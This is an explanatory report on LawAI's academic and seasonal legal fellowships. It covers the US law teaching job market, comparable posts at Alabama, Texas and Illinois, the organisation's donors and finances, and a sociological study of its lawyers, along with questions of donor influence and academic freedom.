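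The first batch of candidates for the next round contained 380 people, according to Leiter Reports' *First FAR distribution has 380 candidates…* (2026). If schools hire about as many people as last time, there will be roughly two jobs for every seven candidates. The competition may be a little weaker than that ratio suggests. The blog's author looked at the CVs of the 16 candidates who listed jurisprudence (legal philosophy) as a preferred subject, and thought two were qualified to teach it and another four might be. But this is one professor's opinion of one subject, and a candidate who is weak in legal philosophy can be strong in something else.

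Lawsky also records whether each new professor had held a fellowship or been a visiting assistant professor (VAP), a very similar post. Neither summary of the 2026 report gives the share who had, but in 2009 it was 61% (58 of 95 new hires), and Stanford Law School puts it above 80% for 2013 and 2014. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, cites Lawsky's finding that about 90% of new hires have a fellowship or a doctorate, and many have both.

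*So You Want to be an Environmental Law Professor…* (Erwin 2022) used Lawsky's data to find that 92% of new environmental law professors between 2011 and 2022 had a fellowship, an additional degree or both. The online version reports that 81% had a fellowship or visiting assistant professorship. The new professors got their first tenure-track job an average of nine years after their first law degree. The most common gap was five years, and the range was two to 24 years.

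A doctorate doesn't usually replace the fellowship. In TaxProf Blog's *The Law Professor Market* (2024), Maya Moritz, a doctoral student, reports that the most common combination among new hires, with or without a PhD, was one fellowship and a clerkship. New hires with PhDs were more likely than those without to have no fellowship, but also more likely to have two.

These figures cover only the people who got jobs, so they don't show how much a fellowship improves a candidate's chances. Suppose a hypothetical market has 380 candidates, 300 of whom have held a fellowship. If schools hire 100 people and 80 of them are former fellows, then 27% of the fellows got a job (80 of 300), and so did 25% of everyone else (20 of 80). Former fellows would make up 80% of new professors, even though the fellowship made almost no difference to anyone's chances. The real advantage is probably larger, but Lawsky's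 data can't show how large. According to Stanford, more than half of the fellows who applied for entry-level jobs in the 2013 season failed to get one.

### LawAI's Academic Fellowship

LawAI pays its academic fellows to spend two years writing law review articles and preparing for the job market. They don't have to teach. Each fellow has a mentor who is a professor affiliated with LawAI. Before the fellow applies for jobs, other affiliates hold practice interviews and comment on the application. Fellows can work remotely but must spend at least a month a year with LawAI's staff in Washington or Cambridge.

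Applicants don't need publications, but they do need to show that they can write. LawAI also looks for strong law school grades and some combination of a clerkship, legal practice, law review work, publications, a research agenda or another degree. These criteria are close to a hiring committee's, since LawAI is trying to pick people whom committees will want two years later.

A two-year fellowship can leave less than a year to prepare for the academic job market. LawAI may allow fellows to start as late as September 2027, and a fellow who did so would finish in September 2029. To begin teaching that autumn, the fellow would have to register with AALS in August 2028, eleven months into the fellowship. Law reviews accept most of their articles in February and March and again in late summer, so the fellow would need a complete draft within about six months of starting to have an acceptance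 to report on the AALS form.

A fellow who started in January 2027 could write for nineteen months before registering in August 2028, but the fellowship would end several months before the teaching job began. LawAI may extend the fellowship by a year for people who have performed well, if it has the money. An extension would cover the months before the job, or give a fellow who started in September a second full year of writing before applying. It would also help someone who doesn't get a job the first time. Columbia says many candidates have found outstanding jobs in their second or later year of applying, usually after writing a bit more.

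A fellow's choice among the 24 research areas LawAI lists affects which teaching jobs they can get. Law schools often need someone to teach a particular course, especially to first-year students. An article on liability for AI harms supports an application to teach torts, which every American law student takes. Several other areas match standard courses, including constitutional law, administrative law, tax, labour law, antitrust and corporate governance. A fellow who writes about how to tax an economy in which AI does much of the work can apply to teach tax.

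Some of the areas have no obvious place in the curriculum, including the testing of AI systems, AI infrastructure, and "constitutions" (the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave). A fellow could still write about these but would be wise to connect them to a course, for example by comparing a model's constitution with a contract or an agency's internal rules. The EU AI Act is also on the list, though few American schools are likely to need a specialist in it.

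LawAI welcomes methods ranging from economics and history to critical legal studies and conservative legal thought. It considers applicants' research interests when selecting fellows, but fellows then choose their own questions. This is one of several promises LawAI makes about academic freedom.

Applications closed on 31 July 2026. LawAI does not appear to have announced the first fellows, and it hasn't said how many it planned to take.

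### The posts at Alabama and Texas

Alabama's AI Risk Governance Fellow works in a law school, under Yonathan Arbel. According to University of Alabama School of Law's *Law Visiting Professorship*, the fellow does original research, teaches, organises scholarly events on law and AI safety, and helps with media work. The school offers mentoring and coaching for the job market. It accepts a PhD in a related field in place of a JD, and its suggested topics include some that LawAI doesn't list, such as criminal law and environmental law. Arbel's articles, listed on University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies*, include one in the *New York University Law Review* on using AI to interpret contracts, so the fellow would have a mentor who has published on AI in a leading journal. That page listed no fellow in mid-July 2026.

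Most fellows will need the one renewal that the contract allows. A fellow who arrives in August and leaves the following summer has to register with AALS the week they arrive, with whatever writing they already have. A fellow with a second year can register after twelve months, on about the same timetable as someone who starts at LawAI in September.

The University of Texas seems to have used its fellowship to bring in someone with an established record in AI law rather than to train a beginner. Its first AI Innovation and Law Fellow, Kevin Frazier, had already been an assistant professor at St. Thomas University College of Law, according to Texas Law, and a senior research fellow at LawAI.

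The table also includes a typical general fellowship, from The Faculty Lounge's *Illinois Law Seeks VAP’s* (2025).

| | LawAI | Alabama | Texas | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two years, possibly three | One year, renewable once | Unclear | One or two years |
| Pay | $130,000 a year | "Nationally competitive" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Teaching | Optional | Required | Unclear | One course a semester |
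| Other duties | A month a year with staff; some travel | Events and media work | Unclear | No administration |
| Subject | Transformative AI | AI risk and safety | AI | Any |

### A think tank or a law school?

An Illinois fellow who stays two years teaches four courses, and a new teacher has to prepare every class from scratch. A LawAI fellow avoids that work, which probably saves enough time to write a second article. That is a strong argument for LawAI, since hiring committees care most about scholarship.

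But the lack of law professors may matter more than the lack of teaching. A former Stanford fellow, writing for AALS, enjoyed teaching a course on mergers but most valued mentoring and the chance to watch scholars at work. Professors presented their research to one another over lunch, and more advanced fellows gave advice about publishing and interviews. By the time this fellow went on the job market, the job talk was familiar. A LawAI fellow working from home would hear far fewer such talks, and might give their first one to the people deciding whether to hire them.

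To make up for this, LawAI encourages fellows to spend time at a university and may help them find a host, which would also give them access to a library. It may also be able to arrange some teaching. The university stay looks more useful than the teaching, since Columbia warns that a hiring committee will take little interest in part-time teaching at another school, except perhaps for the students' evaluations.

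LawAI gives fellows a generous research budget that covers books, journals, legal databases such as Westlaw, and contractors who edit articles and check footnotes. Fellows can also hire LawAI's seasonal fellows as research assistants. LawAI provides another $5,000 a year for professional development and at least $5,000 for travel to conferences, workshops and job talks. Candidates normally pay their own way to the AALS conference, though schools cover campus visits.

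Funding does not easily give a fellowship standing with hiring committees. Columbia Law School's *Fellowships and VAPs* lists established programmes such as Harvard's Climenko Fellowship, and a committee can look up where their former fellows now teach. LawAI's programme is new, so its first fellows will have no predecessors to point to. The Volokh Conspiracy describes hiring committees as relatively risk-averse, and some professors may wonder whether a think tank's fellow is a scholar or an advocate.

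Much will therefore depend on the mentors. Law schools usually contact a candidate's referees themselves, and Stanford says even a two-line email from a professor can get a committee to look at an application. Stanford also says schools are much more likely to want someone whom a similar school wants, so a LawAI mentor who gets one good school interested could make a large difference.

LawAI's fellowship looks best for someone who already has a draft article and professors who will recommend them, and who mainly needs time. A lawyer who has practiced for years and lost touch with academics would probably do better at a law school, even if they had to teach a course.

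### Britain and continental Europe

British universities advertise each lectureship as it becomes available, and candidates apply directly because there is no equivalent of the AALS register. AcademicJobs' *Understanding the Role of Law Faculty in Higher Education* names jobs.ac.uk as the usual place to look. A law lecturer normally needs a doctorate, or to be close to completing one, so the years of research that an American candidate does as a fellow often come earlier, during the PhD.

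The path varies across the rest of Europe. In Germany, a candidate for a chair in law has traditionally written a Habilitation, a second major work after the doctorate, though universities also appoint junior professors without one. Many European journals use peer review and don't let authors submit an article to several journals at once, so publication can be slow.

LawAI designed its Academic Fellowship only for people who plan to teach in the US, but European scholars can still benefit from the seasonal fellowship. Ludivine Stewart, who was finishing a PhD when she became an EU fellow, could use an article written during a summer fellowship to show that she can work on a second subject. British and European universities wouldn't accept such an article in place of a doctorate.

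### Articles by former fellows

Columbia suggests that lawyers who want to teach develop an idea and do some research, then take about three months off to write an article if their employers will allow it. A seasonal fellowship offers nearly the same arrangement, with pay and a supervisor. Fellows could finish a draft in ten weeks if they arrive with a question and a reading list, but probably not if they spend the first month choosing a topic.

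Colin Bradley is the best example of what a summer fellowship can contribute. His two projects from 2021 appeared in the Yale and Stanford law reviews. One was the article on electoral districts. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) lists the other as "Solidarity, Legitimacy, and the Janus Double Bind", which appears to refer to *Janus v. AFSCME*, the 2018 Supreme Court decision that stopped public-sector unions from charging fees to workers who hadn't agreed to pay. Many professors never publish in either journal, so both articles would stand out in an application. LPP didn't report whether Bradley went on the teaching market.

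Amal Sethi, another 2021 fellow, became interested in longtermism during his fellowship. In 2022, while at the University of Hamburg, he organised the first conference on longtermism and the law with LPP. Thirty people took part, and some of their papers appeared on *Verfassungsblog*, a well-regarded site on constitutional law. One participant later told LPP that two pieces written for the site had grown into full papers.

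None of the seven former seasonal fellows with a known later job became a US law professor. Most documented moves between LawAI and American law schools involve people who were already professors, including Frazier and John Bliss. Bliss was teaching at Denver during his senior fellowship at LPP.

Seasonal fellows no longer have Bradley's freedom to write about unions and voting, but an academic fellow can write one article on AI and another on something else. That may be sensible, because a school that needs someone to teach constitutional law will want to see that the candidate can write about topics in that field that don't involve AI.

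## Who pays for the fellowships, and does that shape the research?

Donations pay for nearly everything LawAI does, including the fellowships. Only some of the donors are publicly known, and most of those have close ties to effective altruism. Critics of that movement say its money draws talented people towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that are already happening. John Bliss, who joined the organisation while studying it, provides the most detailed evidence on how this works among lawyers.

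### Where the money comes from

LawAI files its US tax returns as Legal Priorities Inc, a version of its old name. ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* gives the main figures.

| Year | Income | Share from donations | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,000 | 100% | $50,000 | $106,000 |
| 2021 | $750,000 | 100% | $439,000 | $414,000 |
| 2022 | $1.46 million | 100% | $1.14 million | $728,000 |
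| 2023 | $963,000 | 90% | $1.12 million | $226,000 |
| 2024 | $7.85 million | 98% | $2.06 million | $6.02 million |

From its founding to the end of 2022, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) applied for 14 grants. Funders approved ten in full and three in part, and one was still pending. This suggests that LPP mostly applied to funders who already agreed with it. It relied mainly on large grantmakers in the effective altruism community, some of which were cutting back. LPP wanted to avoid depending on one or a few donors, but thought this would be hard for anyone working on a neglected subject.

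LPP hoped to raise at least $1.1 million in 2023 to continue operating at the same level, but its income fell short. It ended the year with enough money for about ten weeks at its usual rate of spending. Its net assets fell by $502,000, although it spent only $153,000 more than it took in. The reason for the difference isn't in the published figures, but LPP may have returned a grant or corrected its accounts.

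Donations to LawAI rose almost ninefold in 2024, to $7.7 million. American charities don't have to publish their donors' names, so outsiders can't tell from the tax returns whether the increase came from one donor or several. LawAI finished the year with enough money for about 14 months at its 2025 rate of spending, so it could survive the loss of a large donor for a while. It may also find new donors, because Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* recommends it to entrepreneurs who have promised to give money away.

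Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the best-documented donor. It gave LPP $170,000 for general support in June 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project*. It also recommended the $75,000 grant for the summer fellowship. If LPP received both grants that year, they made up 28% of its donations. The EA Forum page on LawAI also links to 2021 grant rounds by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, but doesn't give amounts. FTX's Future Fund was another early supporter.

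Some of these donors have an interest in how governments regulate AI. Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Strict regulation could cost Anthropic money but hurt smaller competitors more, so it isn't obvious which rules would suit the two investors.

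Donors can also affect a programme through timing and conditions. The money for the Legal Priorities Project's (LPP's) 2022 Summer Institute arrived only in late April, so staff had to organise the event in a hurry. For the 2023 fellowship, a funder would pay only if there were suitable applicants. LPP didn't name the funder, but a reader guessed that it was Open Philanthropy, and the $75,000 grant is consistent with that guess. LPP also didn't explain who would decide which applicants were suitable. If the funder decided, it had some say over who became a fellow. Otherwise, the condition only protected it from paying for a failed round.

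Open Philanthropy has supported other legal programmes too. Its grant record *UCLA School of Law* lists a gift of $1,536,222 in May 2017, before LPP existed, for a fellowship, research and meetings on the governance of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also recommended $846,265 for the Vista Institute for AI Policy. A student can take a course at Vista and then spend a summer at LawAI, and the same funder has supported both.

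### Bliss's study of the lawyers

For *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss observed 59 of LPP's online meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022 and read its internal documents. Bliss also interviewed 53 people, including LPP staff, LPP summer fellows and advocates at other organisations, and attended more than twenty conferences and workshops.

Most lawyers who work for social change start with a cause they care about or a community that asks for help. The people Bliss studied instead tried to choose a cause by asking how many people a problem affects and how badly, whether others already work on it, and whether anyone can do much about it. LPP at first prioritized engineered pandemics over AI because it saw more that lawyers could do about unsafe laboratories, and it moved towards AI when that changed.

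This method favours very large dangers, even unlikely ones. One participant thought that reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from 15% to 10% would be a major win. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, the expected benefit is

(0.15 − 0.10) × 8 billion = 400 million lives

without counting future generations. Even a project that reduced the chance by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives on average. A lawsuit that restored benefits to a thousand families could hardly compete. But nobody can tell whether a law review article reduces the chance by one in 100,000, by one in a billion or not at all. At one in a billion, the expected benefit is eight lives, and the lawsuit may well be the better choice.

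Once the lawyers had chosen a goal, they worked backwards from it. In one internal plan, LPP wanted policymakers to know and value research on existential risk, so it would build relationships with them and encourage its affiliates to take policy jobs. LPP also considered what would happen if it did nothing. Before commenting on a United Nations declaration on future generations, it debated at length whether its comments would change anything and what else its staff could do with the time.

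Bliss found four norms that supported this way of working. The first was uncertainty, and people distrusted anyone who sounded too sure. The second was careful deliberation in place of strong emotion, and some participants noticed how little they felt about the billions of people they hoped to protect. The third was friendly dissent. Weekly meetings opened with achievements and thanks, and members often asked for a round of counterarguments. The fourth was a weak group identity based on shared standards of reasoning, and many participants hesitated to call themselves effective altruists or longtermists.

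All this should make it easier for a fellow to disagree. Bliss saw more questioning of basic assumptions at LPP than in universities, but one participant worried that people might become too nice to object. Participants also said they often played down uncertainty with policymakers, who don't like it. That is a bad habit for legal researchers because their readers need to know when the law is unsettled.

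The lawyers found it much harder to say whom they worked for. A client can give a lawyer instructions and dismiss one who ignores them, but future people can do neither. Some participants therefore denied that they represented future people. Others thought it safe to assume that future people would want to survive, have their basic needs met and keep their options open. One suggested that the lawyers hold themselves accountable through the integrity of their own moral reasoning.

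They also disagreed about what they owed the living. One participant said it might be "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of people alive today, who tend to ignore unlikely dangers. Most felt accountable to living people as well. Some reminded themselves that the $5,000 they spent on an event could have saved a child's life.

Bliss agrees that existential risk matters and admits that good relations with LPP probably influenced some interpretations. The University of Denver funded the study, but Bliss invited participants to comment on a draft and later spent a year in residence at LPP. LPP listed the article among its papers for 2022. The fieldwork also predates LawAI's current programmes. Bliss observed a remote team of about a dozen people who talked openly about longtermism, and LawAI's larger staff and its fellows may now think and work quite differently.

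### Does the money favour some harms over others?

Most of the critics Bliss cites write about longtermism or existential risk in general. Jennifer Szalai wrote in the *New York Times* that scholars of existential risk tend to rank immediate needs far below speculative dangers. Emily Frey and Noah Giansiracusa suggested in the *Boston Globe* that technology billionaires like the subject because it makes their own expertise seem essential. Bliss replies that the public critics generally knew nothing about the lawyers.

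AI policy fellowships have also drawn criticism. In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit. Critics told him that this network was drawing Washington's attention to distant risks, and that some of the rules it favoured could help the leading AI companies. His reporting concerns people working inside government. A fellow writing a law review article has much less influence over a bill, although LawAI's staff do brief congressional aides.

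Open Philanthropy classed its grants for LPP's fellowship and for Vista under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", a category that would hardly have covered a project on racial bias in software that helps judges set bail. But the founders had chosen their priorities before they had any large donors. And in 2021, when LPP already depended on these grantmakers, it still let Colin Bradley write about voting and union fees.

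It seems likely that donors chose to fund people who already wanted to study catastrophe, rather than ordering LPP to study it. That choice also shapes research, because an equally able group of lawyers worried about bail software would have had to find money elsewhere.

LPP would answer that many lawyers already study discrimination and privacy, while few study catastrophic risks. This argument was more convincing in 2021 than it is now. State legislatures, the European Commission and large law firms all work on frontier AI, so it is less neglected by LPP's own test. But it may also be more important and easier to influence than it was in 2021.

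The two kinds of harm also overlap. Whistleblower protection helps engineers who report discriminatory models as well as those who report dangerous ones. One participant in the 2022 Summer Institute told LPP four months later that they had continued their research on algorithmic discrimination, so contact with LPP didn't turn everyone towards research on catastrophic risks.

### Does selection narrow opinion?

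LPP wanted its 2023 fellows to be willing to engage with existential risk from AI. LawAI chooses its academic fellows partly by how well their interests match its own. It expects AI to be transformative, and asks whether applicants' interests suit changes on that scale. A scholar who expects AI to matter about as much as the spreadsheet would have trouble with that question, however good their work. LawAI welcomes both critical and conservative legal thought, but these schools differ in method and politics, and people from either could share its view of AI.

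Every research centre looks for people who care about its subject, and a cancer institute can reasonably reject someone who wants to study arthritis. But people disagree about how dangerous AI is. If most of those who doubt that the danger is great never apply or don't get in, the fellows can disagree about everything else and still give officials a misleading idea of what lawyers think.

A fellowship may also change the opinions of the people it admits. Bliss reports that an LPP member led an eleven-week programme for about sixty law students in Nairobi. At first, some thought longtermism "almost ridiculous" beside poverty, hunger and corruption. By the end, according to the organiser's survey, the students rated people in the far future as the cause most deserving of concern. The arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have learned which answer the organiser hoped for.

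Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised existential risk research in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper because they feared that criticising leading effective altruists would cost them funding. Such fear could keep some criticism out of print even if donors never asked for that and would not have withdrawn their money. Cremer's account concerns existential risk researchers rather than lawyers, but legal fellowships depend on some of the same donors.

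### Companies as clients and employers

When LPP decided to concentrate on AI, two of its five board members, Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI. Both left the board in September 2023, and O'Keefe later became LawAI's director of research. O'Keefe had helped launch LPP, which is an innocent explanation for his seat, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI influenced the research. But a board oversees an organisation's budget and director, and LPP was about to advise lawmakers on how to regulate OpenAI.

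LawAI also advises paying clients, including companies. Its income from services was $92,650 in 2023 and $151,273 in 2024, according to ProPublica. The 2024 amount was about 2% of its total income that year, so even if all of it came from companies, LawAI depends far more on its donors.

Access to labs may be a bigger problem than fees. Lawyers who advise a lab learn how it tests and releases models, which improves their research, but they may also hesitate to criticise people whose help they will need later. LawAI's guide to California's SB 53 is some evidence against this, since it encourages engineers to press their employers for more detailed safety reports than the law requires.

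Fellows who want to work for a lab face the same conflict. An article arguing for strict liability is a risky writing sample to send to OpenAI's legal department, so a fellow might soften it or choose another topic. US federal officials seeking a job with a company must generally stay out of government matters that affect it. LawAI could ask fellows to follow a similar rule, or at least to tell their supervisors when they apply to a lab.

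### What LawAI promises academic fellows

LawAI has made written commitments to its academic fellows that address several of these worries. It won't let outside funders direct or veto their research or influence who is hired. Fellows choose their own questions, methods and conclusions, and LawAI encourages them to reach their own conclusions even if these are critical of LawAI or its funders. They can submit articles to journals without needing LawAI's approval. They don't have to do consulting, and can ask LawAI never to approach them about it.

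These are strong promises, and hiring committees have reason to want them. Part of the protection is contractual, because the confidentiality agreement that fellows sign will exclude their scholarship. But the exclusion doesn't cover LawAI's confidential information, so a fellow who learned something alarming about a client while consulting might be unable to publish it. That is a good reason for fellows to avoid consulting altogether.

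The commitments also leave LawAI some influence. Employees who have donated to LawAI may take part in hiring. A third year depends on performance and funding, and a fellow needs good references from mentors in LawAI's network. A fellow who wants to criticize LawAI's best-known idea might wait until they have a teaching job. Fellows at law schools depend on their mentors too, but they can usually get references from other faculty at the school.

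### Do seasonal fellows have the same freedom?

LawAI's commitments apply to academic fellows, and seasonal fellows work under different conditions. Seasonal fellows on the EU track choose topics that fit the team's priorities, and some US fellows help with staff projects or advise companies. For 2023, LPP planned for most fellows to work on topics defined by its staff and "partner organizations", so an outside group could have set a fellow's question. An academic fellow can also hire a seasonal fellow as a research assistant, who then has little control over the conclusions.

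Some of this is reasonable, because LawAI has to stand behind a memo it sends to a government and so needs to approve the text. But LawAI would lose little by extending the promise of publication without approval to articles under a fellow's own name. A seasonal fellow who hopes for a job at LawAI would still have a reason to be careful.

People connected with LawAI do disagree in print. Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan differ on how much tort law can do. Two summer fellows helped write the workshop report that included objections to law-following AI. Bliss wrote that the community around LPP was disproportionately white, male and educated at elite institutions, and that this might make it less sensitive to present suffering.

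Most of these arguments are about how the law should deal with dangerous AI, and Bliss, though critical, shares LPP's main concern. An article by a fellow arguing that the danger is exaggerated, or that LawAI's donors are wasting their money, would be a much stronger test of LawAI's promises. Applications for the first academic fellowships closed only in July 2026, so the academic fellows, who have the clearest right to publish such an article, have had little or no time to write one.
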